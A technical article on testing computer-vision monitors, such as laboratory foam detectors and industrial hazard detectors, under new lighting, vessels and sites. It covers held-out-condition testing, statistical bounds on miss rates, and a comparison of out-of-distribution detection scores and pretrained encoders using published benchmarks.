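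Each of the three datasets has its own test images, and it is unclear from the article whether the LabPics model was tested on infusion bags. If all three models were tested on infusion images, adding laboratory scenes lowered the score by six points. If each was tested on its own dataset's images, the two separate models would average about 80% over the mixed test set, weighted by the number of images, and the mixed model scored six points higher. The table therefore supports opposite advice about mixing datasets, depending on which test images were used.

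Sunwoo and colleagues also applied the infusion model to 50 images taken under different lights. Mean IoU was 0.932 under standard indoor lighting, 0.929 under fluorescent lamps, 0.921 in bright daylight and 0.907 in low light. These results are mildly reassuring for a clear liquid in a familiar container. But each condition had only about a dozen images, the article doesn't establish that all the lighting was new to the model, and a mean IoU can obscure a complete failure to detect the liquid in a single image.

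A spin coater spreads a drop of solution into a thin film by spinning the glass plate under it. It offers a laboratory test with a real change of equipment. Fischer, Hiegle and Röhm (2026), in *In Situ Contact Angle Measurement for Autonomous Spin Coating in Self-Driving Labs*, want a robot to try material combinations that nobody has coated before. Their camera measures the contact angle, which is the angle between the edge of the drop and the plate. A small angle means the liquid spreads well. They trained the network for this measurement on 406 images from seven experimental campaigns, with 41 of the images used for validation. The images covered varied materials and angles from 4° to 118°.

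Fischer and colleagues then validated the angle measurement only with water on glass. They acknowledge that they have yet to test organic solvents, polymer solutions and the other liquids the robot is meant to explore. Even with water, the system read about 2° too low during an eleven-hour run with 35 plates, in which the true angle rose from roughly 5° to 10°. They attribute this error to sparse training data below 15°. If a new liquid beads up on the plate at an angle above 90°, the software misplaces the base of the drop and returns an ordinary-looking angle below 90°.

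The team also tested the network's estimates of plate rotation on a second spin coater, without retraining. The standard deviation of the error rose from 0.8° to 2.3°, still well within what the robot's gripper tolerates. It's hard to say why the error increased, because the camera, lighting, surroundings and plate size all changed together, and the smaller plate filled only about 40% as many pixels. The team also chose the best setting for the fitting step on each machine separately, so the second machine was not entirely unseen. A test that changed only the lamp, then only the camera, would have been more useful to other laboratories.

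### Hazard detectors at new industrial sites

*Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots* (2025) reports that surveys of construction safety repeatedly list differences between sites and the cost of retraining among the main barriers to using such models. But few tests try a finished detector at a new plant. Most of the evidence comes from training a model on one image collection and testing it on another.

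Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) assembled 123,696 images from public sources for *Cross-Domain Fire Detection Across Indoor and Outdoor Scenes*. The best model trained on labelled indoor scenes classified 89.44% of outdoor test images correctly. The best model trained on labelled outdoor scenes classified 79.10% of indoor test images correctly. A model that classified every indoor image as fire would score about 68%, if the test images have the same proportion of fire images as the whole indoor set. Indoor lamps, screens and shiny surfaces may explain the lower accuracy on indoor images.

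These figures are also optimistic for a new site. All the methods compared had access to unlabelled images from the target scenes during training, and the group reported each model at the point in training where it did best on the target test set. An installer could collect unlabelled images at a new plant, so the adaptation is realistic. However, the installer could not choose the best point in training, because that requires labelled fires from the plant.

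In two other studies of fire datasets, the loss depended heavily on the model and on the pair of datasets. In *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection* (2026), most networks exceeded 92% accuracy on the dataset they were trained on. Their accuracy varied more on another wildfire dataset, where ResNet50, one of the steadier designs, reached 89.7%. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall for the fire class, was 81.9%. *Eyes on the Environment* (2025) describes a classifier that scored 99.30% on its own dataset and 94.41% on another, where its error rate was about eight times as high. With other pairings of training and test data in the same study, accuracy was as low as 15.01%.

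Published scores for protective-equipment detectors are often weaker evidence of robustness than they first appear. *Detection of unsafe workplace behaviors* tested a helmet and fall detector on a public helmet dataset without retraining, and AP@0.5 fell only from 92.6% to 89.8%. The test rightly excluded images used in training, but the training set included other images from the same public dataset. *Automated non-PPE detection on construction sites using YOLOv10 and transformer architectures* covers missing helmets, masks, vests, gloves and shoes, and reports a mean AP@0.5 of 88.22% in bright light and 86.42% in dim light. Both lighting conditions come from one dataset, so the gap measures how hard dim images are, not how the model performs under lighting absent from its training data. *LHAT-YOLO*, another helmet study, split its 24,726 images at random, so its scores don't show how the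 detector would perform at a new site either.

The widest gap was in underground mining. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary and Fine-Tuned Object Detectors for Underground Mine Personnel Detection* compared detectors trained on mine images with general detectors that find whatever a text prompt names and had no training on the mine. F1 was 0.84–0.87 for the mine-trained detectors and 0.32–0.55 for the general ones. For partly hidden workers, recall was 0.920 for one mine-trained detector and 0.386 for one general detector. These are different kinds of model, so the gap can't be attributed to the new site alone. It is still a reason not to install a general detector underground just because it is known to work well elsewhere.

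### Withhold one condition, then combine changes

An installer can get a cleaner answer than most of these studies by leaving out one condition at a time. For the foam monitor, the procedure might go as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a pass, such as an alarm before the foam comes within three centimetres of the vent, and a limit on false alarms during calm runs.
2. Remove every run in one vessel from the training images, train the model, and test it both on that vessel and on new runs in the familiar ones. Repeat this for each vessel.
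3. Do the same with each family of reactions and each lamp, and with each site if there is more than one.
4. Withhold two conditions together and test all four combinations.

Without the comparison in step 2, a low score on the flask could mean that the monitor is weak everywhere. Running the same recipe in both vessels makes the comparison fairer. The withheld runs must also not influence any other choice, including when to stop training and where to set the alarm threshold. After the test, the model that goes into service can train on all the images, since the test estimates how such a model performs on the next unfamiliar vessel.

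Chemists group reactions by mechanism, but the camera records appearance, so "black suspensions" or "strongly coloured solutions" may be better groups to withhold from training than "hydrogenations". Withholding one recipe is not enough if near-identical ones remain in the training data. For foam, the team can often imitate a hazardous mixture with detergent, a gas supply and a harmless pigment, then compare its appearance with a few real runs.

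Sites are the hardest to withhold from training, because most laboratories have only one. *Industrial Kinematic Trajectory Model (IKTM)* (2026) offers a precedent that uses industrial vehicle data rather than cameras. It trained on one site, tested on three others, and published how the fleets differed so that readers could judge how much each test site differed from the first. A laboratory with a single room can run a weaker version of this test by withholding one fume hood, but the result then applies to another hood in that room, not to another building.

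Step 4 is there because single changes can look harmless. Suppose that a model trained without the flask and without the hood lamp misses foam this often:

| | Ceiling LEDs | Hood lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar reactor | 1 of 50 runs | 3 of 50 runs |
| New flask | 4 of 50 runs | 21 of 50 runs |

The lamp adds two misses and the flask adds three. If the effects were additive, the combination would produce about six misses in total, but it produces 21, perhaps because the lamp reflects in the curved wall. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real mechanism. Six vessels and five lighting conditions give 30 such pairs, so a team short of time should start with those likely to cause optical problems: narrow necks with side lamps, dark mixtures with automatic exposure, and clear liquids in front of a busy background.

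### Real lamps and simulated ones

Changing the light in software takes much less work than changing it in the room. The simplest method multiplies every pixel by a constant, but it gets reflections on glass wrong. If a lamp's reflection has saturated a pixel at 255, halving the pixel value gives 128, whereas halving the lamp's brightness may leave the pixel at 255 because the reflection was far brighter than the camera could record. Multiplication also can't move a highlight, cast a shadow or add the noise that comes with a dark scene.

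Simple corruptions can still expose a fragile model. In *Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025), a detector for industrial parts missed objects under moderate simulated corruption, although it had found them in the clean images. A failure like this is worth retesting with a real lamp. Passing a simulated test is much weaker evidence of how the model will handle real changes.

*Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) tested a vehicle detector with an ordinary camera in simulated construction sites. In a sandy yard, its average precision (AP) was 10.4% by day and 11.1% under floodlights at night, but it fell to 0.3% when the floodlights were dimmed tenfold. In a yard full of steel reinforcement, AP was zero by day and by night because the steel cages produced one false box across most of the frame. The absolute scores are low because the rendered vehicles don't resemble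 the real ones used in training. Still, the results show that accuracy can hold up across a large change in lighting and then collapse, so a test needs several lamp levels, not just "day" and "night".

A good score in simulation can be badly misleading. *Towards automatic smoke detector inspection* (2026) tested models that find smoke alarms in images of industrial buildings. One model, trained and validated on generated images, reached an AP@0.5 of 0.989 in validation but only 0.220, 0.434 and 0.007 on three test sets. Training on generated and real images together, with real images for validation, raised the test scores to 0.803, 0.911 and 0.696. Generated images were evidently useful as extra training data, but validation scores on them did not show how well the model would perform on the test sets. The same caution applies to *SafeGuard ASF* (2026), an industrial safety robot whose F1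 of 94.2% for fire was measured in a simulated plant lit at 0.1 to 1,000 lux.

Staging real changes can take little time and equipment. The dataset for *FM-Net*, a smoke and flame detector, includes test fires filmed in a combustion room under varied lamps, imitated window light and lights switched briefly on and off. The purpose was to diversify the dataset, but the same routine would work as a test if those recordings stayed out of training. For the reactor, a tester could stage most of the lighting list in an afternoon with a dimmer, a movable lamp and a blind. Simulation can help decide which combinations to stage first, but the miss rate should come from the staged runs.

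### How many runs are enough

Suppose that the monitor catches the foam in every one of n hazard runs, meaning runs in which foam really does rise. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A team that sees no misses in 300 independent runs can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about 0.99%.

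| Independent hazard runs, no misses | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound applies to the mix of conditions in the test. If the 300 runs are spread evenly over six vessels, each vessel has 50 runs, and the bound for each vessel rises to 5.8%. If black suspensions make up one run in a hundred, a monitor that misses foam in all of them can still have an overall miss rate of 1%. A team that cares about black suspensions needs to test enough of them separately.

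Frames from the same run aren't independent, because they usually share the same mistake. A common correction divides the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per run and ρ is the correlation between errors within a run. If ρ is 0.9, 3,000 frames from ten runs of 300 carry about as much information as 11 independent frames. The 672 test images of the Sartorius foam classifier all came from one video, so they count as a single run.

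Runs can depend on each other too. Three hundred runs in one new flask provide little evidence about new vessels in general, because the sample size for that question is the number of vessels withheld. If six are withheld and the monitor fails on none of them, it could still fail on up to 39% of comparable vessels (first row of the table). Even that figure is valid only if the six were selected at random, which is seldom true of glassware from one cupboard.

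One miss in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the team would need 473 runs with at most one miss to bring it below 1%. The team should set the number of runs in advance, because continuing until the result looks good makes the calculation invalid. If it retrains the model after a miss, the count restarts from zero because the earlier runs tested a different model.

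## Score each image from the monitor's own outputs and features

Simple image checks can't catch a crust of floating solids, so an OOD detector also needs a signal that depends on what is in the picture. The cheapest source of one is the monitor itself. A ResNet-18, the network in Austerjost's foam monitor, turns each image into 512 numbers, its *features*. The last layer combines these into one number per label, the *logits*:

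z = W·h + b

Here h is the list of features, and W and b are weights learned in training. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers have built OOD scores from the features, the logits and the probabilities, and most of these scores don't require retraining the monitor. With an object detector, the scores are computed for each box, so areas where the model draws no box get no score.

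### Softmax probability and energy

The simplest score uses the monitor's confidence in its own answer:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ),  OOD score = 1 − max pₖ

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) proposed this maximum softmax probability in *A baseline for detecting misclassified and out-of-distribution examples in neural networks*. It needs only the probabilities, so it works even with a commercial monitor whose maker keeps the network closed, and it takes almost no extra computation. It typically fails when the monitor gives a confident answer to an unfamiliar image. It can also flag a familiar kind of image. For example, a thin first layer of foam may get a probability near 0.5 because it is a borderline case, and the detector will then flag it even if the training set has plenty of similar images.

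Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) replaced the probability with an *energy* in *Energy-based out-of-distribution detection*:

E = −ln Σₖ e^(zₖ)

Suppose a monitor with three labels produces logits of (6, 1, 0) for one image and (2, −3, −4) for another. The gaps between the logits are the same, so the top softmax probability is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶) = 0.991 for both images. Their energies differ, at −6.01 and −2.01, because adding a constant to every logit lowers the energy by that constant but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Familiar images tend to produce a large logit for some label, so the second image, which has the higher energy, counts as less familiar.

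That tendency is not guaranteed. The usual training penalty depends only on the differences between logits, so training doesn't directly fix their overall level.

Energy also needs one logit per label, and some two-label monitors compute only a single score z. Setting the missing logit to zero gives an energy of −6.00 when the monitor is confident of foam (z = 6) but −0.002 when it is equally confident of calm (z = −6), so the detector would keep flagging calm vessels as out-of-distribution. The developer would have to retrain the monitor with two outputs or use its features instead.

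### Distances between features

With two labels, W has only two rows, so the 512 features can change in at least 510 independent directions without altering either logit. A dark suspension could shift the features far in those directions without affecting softmax probability or energy, but a score computed directly from the features can detect the change.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used the *Mahalanobis distance* in *A simple unified framework for detecting out-of-distribution samples and adversarial attacks*:

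d² = min over labels c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

μ_c is the mean of the features for label c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, d² is the sum of the squared deviations, each divided by that feature's variance. Suppose that two features have variances of 4 and 0.25 and a mean of zero. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from the mean in ordinary (Euclidean) distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 9/4 = 2.25 and 9/0.25 = 36. A value of 3 is unremarkable for a feature with a standard deviation of 2, but it is six standard deviations out for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5.

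The developer needs the labelled training images to compute the means and Σ for this score. For 512 features, Σ has 131,328 distinct entries, which is a lot to estimate from a small laboratory's data. Thousands of frames from twenty runs may give an invertible Σ, but its smallest variances will mostly reflect camera noise within a run. An ordinary new run can then appear very far from the training data. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ reduces this problem.

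The Mahalanobis distance also assumes that the images with each label form a single cluster. Suppose half the foam images have a value of −4 on some feature (white foam on pale mixtures) and half have a value of 4 (brown foam on dark ones). The mean is 0 and the variance is 16. An image with a value of 0, which resembles nothing in the training set, gets a distance of 0, while the foam images get a distance of 1.

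*Nearest-neighbour distance* avoids this assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-distribution detection with deep nearest neighbors*, scaled every feature list to length 1 and measured the distance to the k-th closest training image:

d_k = ‖h/‖h‖ − h₍ₖ₎/‖h₍ₖ₎‖‖

Without the scaling, the image at 0 in the foam example would be 4 units from its nearest neighbour, and the training images would be 0 units from theirs. The method needs stored features for the training images, but no labels. Features for 10,000 images take up about 20 megabytes, and comparing a new image with all of them takes about 5 million multiplications. A ResNet-18 pass takes roughly 1.8 billion, so the comparison adds little time.

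Scoring an image by its distance to the k-th nearest training image, instead of the nearest, is meant to stop one stray training image from making an odd scene look familiar. This can fail with video, because at thirty frames a second, fifty neighbours can come from less than two seconds of a single run. One run with a hand in view could then make every later hand look familiar. Keeping only a few frames from each run prevents this.

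*ViM*, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced it in a paper of the same name. The developer first finds the directions in which the features of the training images vary most. The part of a new image's features outside these directions is the residual, r. ViM multiplies its length by a constant α, chosen so that the average result on the training images equals their average top logit, and treats the product as the logit of an extra label, "unfamiliar":

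ViM score = e^(α‖r‖) / (e^(α‖r‖) + Σₖ e^(zₖ))

If the average top logit is 6 and the average residual length is 1.5, α is 4. An image with logits (6, 1, 0) and a residual of 1.5 scores 0.50. An image with the same logits and a residual of 3 scores 0.998. ViM needs the training features but no labels, and it adds little computing time. It can miss a new condition that shifts the features only along the usual directions. The developer also has to decide how many directions count as usual.

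### Disagreement within an ensemble

An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting values. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) proposed it as a measure of uncertainty in *Simple and scalable predictive uncertainty estimation using deep ensembles*. The idea is that the networks agree where the training images settle the answer and may differ elsewhere. One measure of their disagreement is

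I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

where M is the number of networks, p̄ is their average prediction and H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ is the entropy, which is largest when all labels are equally likely. If two networks give foam probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the average is 0.5 and I is 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637. If both give 0.5, the average is still 0.5 but I is zero. A borderline layer of foam therefore need not raise the score, as it would with softmax probability.

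Five networks take five times as long to train and run as one. Five copies of the glassware model of Li, Yang and colleagues, sharing one graphics card, would process about three images a second instead of 14, which is still fast enough to monitor foam. More seriously, all five networks can learn the same incidental cue, such as the reflection of the hood window, and give the same wrong answer.

### Changes that the features leave out

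A distance between features can reveal a change in an image only if the features record that change. Austerjost filmed foam with and without dye, which helps keep the classifier from relying on colour as a false cue but also makes the features less likely to retain colour. An orange solution might then produce almost the same 512 numbers as a clear one. Many developers also vary the colours of training images at random to make a network more robust, which tends to have the same effect.

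*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a ResNet-18 trained to separate airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. When the model was then shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The training task had not required features that separate dogs from cats. A foam monitor trained on two labels may be equally poor at separating foam from a crust of pale solids.

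They also measured how much the features of larger networks could reveal at best. For this they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate the harder sets. A laboratory that has staged runs with a new lamp or flask can repeat the test on its own monitor, keeping whole runs out of training. If the linear classifier can't tell the hood-lamp runs from the ceiling-light runs, the installer should not expect much from any distance in the same features. (Strictly speaking, nearest-neighbour distance isn't linear and could still do better.)

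A large gap between the linear classifier and the ordinary score suggests instead that the score gives too much weight to irrelevant features. Li, Lu and colleagues raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful directions. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the best directions for one set made detection worse on others. An installer who tunes a score on the hood lamp should therefore test it again on the flask and the dark suspension.

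Lighting changes and new kinds of event tend to show up in different layers of a network. A new lamp alters brightness, contrast and colour across much of the image. Early and middle layers still carry that information, but the last layers tend to discard it because the correct label doesn't depend on it. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes its features for covariate shift from the sixth block of a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches), not from the network's final output. A crust of solids, by contrast, consists of ordinary edges and colours in an unusual arrangement. Its early-layer features may look normal, so later features are likely to work better.

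### How the scores rank in benchmarks

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2025) contains the broadest recent comparison. It tests about twenty scores, including one it introduces, on networks that others had trained. The table gives AUROC for five of the scores on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. "Near" means new classes that resemble the familiar ones, and "far" means very different images, such as textures. The last three columns cover covariate shift, using corrupted images, images in other styles such as drawings, and newly collected photographs of the same classes.

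| Score | Near | Far | Corrupted | Other styles | Collected afresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| ViM | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.57 |

Softmax and energy do best on near-familiar classes, while ViM and nearest-neighbour distance do slightly better on far images and corruptions. This order doesn't hold for every training set. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, nearest-neighbour distance ranks first overall and beats softmax even on near-familiar images (0.91 against 0.88), but on ImageNet it ranks sixteenth of 21. A foam monitor has two labels and a fixed view of one vessel, so an installer can't tell from either ranking which score will work best on the reactor.

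*Relative Mahalanobis distance* improves on the weak result for the Mahalanobis distance, at least for some networks. It subtracts the distance to a single cloud fitted to all the training images, whatever their label, so features that vary for reasons unrelated to the label count for less. In Mondal and colleagues' benchmark, it raises the AUROC for near-familiar ImageNet classes from 0.55 to 0.77. Li, Lu and colleagues also found a gain for ResNets, but little or none for vision transformers.

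Another improvement, temperature scaling, divides the logits by a constant T before the softmax. It gave the highest average in Mondal and colleagues' tests of covariate shift, but it would not help a two-label monitor. With two labels, the top probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−|z₁ − z₂|/T)), so changing T alters the probabilities but not the order of the images, and AUROC stays the same.

All the scores come close to chance on the photographs collected afresh. Gabetni and colleagues explain why small shifts are so hard to detect. If familiar and shifted images are equally common, the lowest error rate that any detector can reach on single images is

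R = ½ · (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A shift with a TV of 0.2 leaves even the best possible detector wrong 40% of the time. A slightly dimmer lamp may be such a shift, and a better score can't recover information that the image doesn't contain.

New classes are also harder to detect when the images are degraded. On covariate-shifted images, *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.63 for softmax and 0.68 for energy. Both changes can occur together at a reactor, where someone may clip on a new lamp and run a new mixture on the same day.

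Benchmarks also differ on whether a detector should flag a new lamp. Mondal and colleagues give a score credit for flagging covariate shift. In the "full-spectrum" test described in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), shifted images of known classes count as familiar, so flagging them lowers the result. Which rule suits the reactor depends on whether the monitor still finds foam under the hood lamp in staged runs. If it does, an OOD alarm for the lamp is a nuisance, but if it misses foam there, the installer wants the alarm. A published AUROC is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which images the researchers counted as familiar.

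### Do these scores measure unfamiliarity at all?

Li, Lu and colleagues think the whole approach is misconceived. Softmax and energy scores reflect how strongly the network favours one of its labels, and a feature distance reflects how unusual an image is in a space built to separate those labels. Neither measures whether the image came from another distribution, and in their view no adjustment to the formulas will change that.

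A monitor that scores images from its own outputs and features can accept unfamiliar images and reject familiar ones. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks. ImageNet photographs that contain several labelled objects are familiar but ambiguous, and logit scores barely separated them from new classes (an AUROC of about 0.6). Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones.

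The usual remedies did not fix this:

- Adding the Mahalanobis and softmax scores together helped some networks with textures, but gave no clear advantage on other images. ViM didn't consistently beat the simpler scores either.
- Training the network to be uncertain about a set of outliers improved the detection of most new classes, but it cut accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%. For a foam monitor, that could mean more missed foam under a new lamp.
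- An extra "anything else" label worked only for things close to its training examples. With cups and skyscrapers as the examples, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines recognised bottles and cans as "anything else" but not hamsters and mice.
- Measures of model uncertainty became less useful as the training set grew, because more data leaves less room for disagreement, even about images unlike any in the set.

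The last point matters less for a small laboratory than for a large company, since the members of an ensemble trained on forty runs will still disagree often. The extra label is also more useful on a reactor than in the open world. A hand in front of the lens and an empty clamp are predictable, so it makes sense to photograph and label them. The label will do little to help detect an unexpected crust.

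Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, are more hopeful about combining signals. Their detector uses energy, how easily a small change would flip the classifier's answer, and whether that answer survives transformations of the image. It had the best average AUROC of 15 methods on images altered to mislead the classifier. But few laboratories face such attacks, and Gursoy and Mansard claim only that the detector is competitive on standard benchmarks.

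*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to keep the scores while accepting much of the criticism. It reserves the term "OOD" for detectors that examine only the input, and treats anything computed from a model's features or outputs as a detector of the model's errors. Under this definition, the right test of a score is how many wrong answers it catches, as Ferreira and colleagues recommend.

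This is a sensible way to use the scores, but confident mistakes remain a problem. If the model confidently classifies an unfamiliar image of a dog as a truck, a confidence score misses both the error and the unfamiliarity.

Dario and colleagues' own experiment shows how much this matters. A small YOLO model had to find the runway in simulated aviation images, and they compared two out-of-distribution detectors. The first recorded the range of the model's logits for correct detections and rejected values outside it. This method is related to the scores above but is not one of them. The second used only the image, checking its brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges.

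| Test images | Images with a model error | Errors caught by logit ranges | Correct answers rejected | Errors caught by image properties | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.2% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Strong brightness change | 60.5% | 20.4% | 9.8% | 60.5% | 39.5% |
| Strong noise | 81.6% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 81.6% | 18.4% |

Of the normal images that the logit detector rejected, 38% contained an error, nearly twice the share in the whole set. For the image-property detector the figure was 21%, hardly better than rejecting images at random. Under strong brightness changes and noise, the logit detector missed most of the errors. The image-property detector caught them all, but only because it rejected every image.

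The scores therefore seem best suited to conditions that already pass the simple image checks, where they can pick out some of the doubtful answers. For a new lamp, the brightness check is the better first test. But both can fail on the same images. With a moderate simulated frosted-glass blur, the model made errors on 38.6% of images, and each detector caught only about a sixth of those errors. Condensation on a reactor may cause similar problems.

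### Choosing a score for the reactor

A laboratory that trained its own foam monitor has everything it needs to compute these scores. It could start by logging energy (if the network has two outputs) and nearest-neighbour distance on the runs it staged with new vessels, mixtures and lamps. The two scores respond to different changes, and with 10,000 stored images they together add less than 1% to the computing time of a ResNet-18. Before setting a threshold, the laboratory should compare the scores on the monitor's wrong answers as well as on the unfamiliar images. If neither score responds to a change that makes the monitor miss foam, the laboratory could next try features from an earlier layer or a separate encoder.

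The last column below combines the benchmark results with the reasoning about features, and none of it comes from tests on reaction vessels.

| Score | Access to the monitor | Labels needed for the score | Added computing time | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Probabilities only | None | Almost none | New events that leave the monitor undecided |
| Energy | One logit per label | None | Almost none | New events that produce weak logits for every label |
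| Relative Mahalanobis | Features of all training images | Foam or no foam for each image | Very small | New events similar to familiar ones, if each label forms one cloud |
| Nearest neighbour | Features of all training images | None | Small, grows with the number of stored images | New vessels or mixtures; lighting, if the features retain it |
| ViM | Features, logits and last-layer weights | None | Very small | Large changes in appearance, including some lighting changes |
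| Ensemble of five | Ability to train five networks | Foam or no foam for each image | Five times the original | Conditions with few training runs |

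## Score each image with a separate pretrained encoder

A monitor's features may leave out anything its task didn't require, such as the colour of a dye. An OOD detector can avoid this by using a separate *encoder*, a network that turns each image into a list of features, so that similar images have similar features. General-purpose encoders such as CLIP and DINOv2 learn from large, varied image collections. CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, and DINOv2 from pictures alone. A laboratory can use either on images from a reactor camera without further training.

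### Building the detector

For the foam monitor, the steps are as follows:

1. Gather the images on which the monitor trained, with and without foam, and keep only a few frames from each run.
2. Pass them through the encoder and save the features. One common version of CLIP produces 512 numbers per image.
3. Store these features as they are, or fit a *density model*, which estimates how common each combination of feature values is.
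4. Pass each new image through the same encoder. Its OOD score is its distance from the stored features, or the negative logarithm of its density.

Step 1 is easy to get wrong. If the installer uses last month's pictures from the live camera, and the new hood lamp was on in half of them, the detector will accept the lamp even though the monitor never trained on it. If the installer uses only calm runs, every foaming run will raise an OOD alarm alongside the hazard alarm, and the operator will be told to distrust a hazard alarm that is probably right.

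A *Gaussian mixture* is a density model that describes the features h as K overlapping clouds:

p(h) = Σₖ πₖ · N(h | μₖ, Σₖ)

Here πₖ is the share of images in cloud k, and μₖ and Σₖ are its centre and spread. Using several clouds handles the case of white and brown foam, where the Mahalanobis distance failed. If the two kinds of foam form clouds centred at −4 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density at 0 is about 1,500 times lower than at either centre, so an image there gets a high OOD score.

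A *normalising flow* is more flexible. It is a network that learns a reversible transformation g, which turns the features into a single standard bell-shaped cloud:

log p(h) = log N(g(h) | 0, I) + log |det J(h)|

The last term corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around h. A flow can fit complicated shapes, but with images from only twenty runs it may fit those runs so closely that images from a new run look unfamiliar.

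### What independence gains

The detector needs nothing from the monitor except its training images, so it works even if the monitor's maker keeps the network closed. (If the maker keeps the training images too, the installer has to substitute pictures from conditions in which the monitor has passed its tests.)

The detector is only partly independent of the monitor, though. Both use the same camera, so glare that hides foam from one hides it from the other. Both also depend on the same training images, so if a hand was in view during several runs, neither will treat a hand as unusual. Many developers start a monitor from public weights such as DINOv2's, and a DINOv2 detector is much less independent of such a monitor than it appears in the diagram. Like any OOD detector, the separate encoder also misses the monitor's mistakes on familiar images.

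### The evidence from driving

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) tests this design on road scenes. It compares four families of encoder: CLIP, DINO, its successor DINOv2, and the image encoder of Grounding DINO, an object detector that takes text prompts. It combines each with five scoring methods: average similarity to all the reference images, similarity to their mean, a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around most of the reference features), a Gaussian mixture and a normalising flow.

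The reference images were the training set of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and the familiar test images were its validation set. For the tests on real bad weather, the group added clear-weather pictures from the bad-weather collection to both sets. This makes it less likely that the detector was only picking up differences between the collections.

Their FPR95 is the reverse of the one defined earlier. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then measure the share of unfamiliar images that also pass and are therefore missed. The table gives this share for one version of each encoder, paired with a normalising flow.

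| Shift | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 16% | 37% | 59% | 46% |
| Objects painted in by software | 2% | 43% | 65% | 69% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 67% | 52% | 83% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% | 21% | 9% | 54% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 47% | 33% | 80% |
| Real rain | 35% | 22% | 58% | 58% |
| Real snow | 4% | 3% | 34% | 28% |

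Even in the best column, a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images would raise about three false OOD alarms an hour on a camera that takes one picture a minute.

The scoring method mattered as much as the encoder. Grounding DINO missed 2% of the painted-in objects when scored with a flow, but 82% when scored by similarity to the mean. With CLIP on the real obstacles, similarity to the mean did better, missing 27% compared with 37% for the flow. It therefore makes sense to choose the encoder and scoring method together.

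DINOv2, a popular default, did poorly on fog and flare. This may be partly because its training encourages features that stay stable when colours change or the picture blurs. That can't be the whole explanation, because DINO's training does much the same and DINO did better on flare.

Keser and colleagues also computed several scores from a road-scene segmentation network's own outputs and features. On obstacles, painted-in objects, dense fog and synthetic rain, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.49–0.50, no better than chance, while Grounding DINO with a flow reached 0.95–1.00. The gap probably overstates the advantage of a separate encoder, because Grounding DINO's encoder is also a different and stronger type of network. CLIP's ResNet-50, which is the same type as in the segmentation network, reached 0.82–0.95. An ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 was slightly better than CLIP's ResNet-50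 on fog and rain but worse on new objects. A laboratory concerned mainly with changes in lighting may not need a foundation model.

Unfamiliarity was also weakly related to errors. When the group ranked images of Indian streets by familiarity and kept only the most familiar quarter, the segmentation network's mean IoU rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. At the threshold used in the table, the detector would have rejected practically every Indian image, including those the network segmented best.

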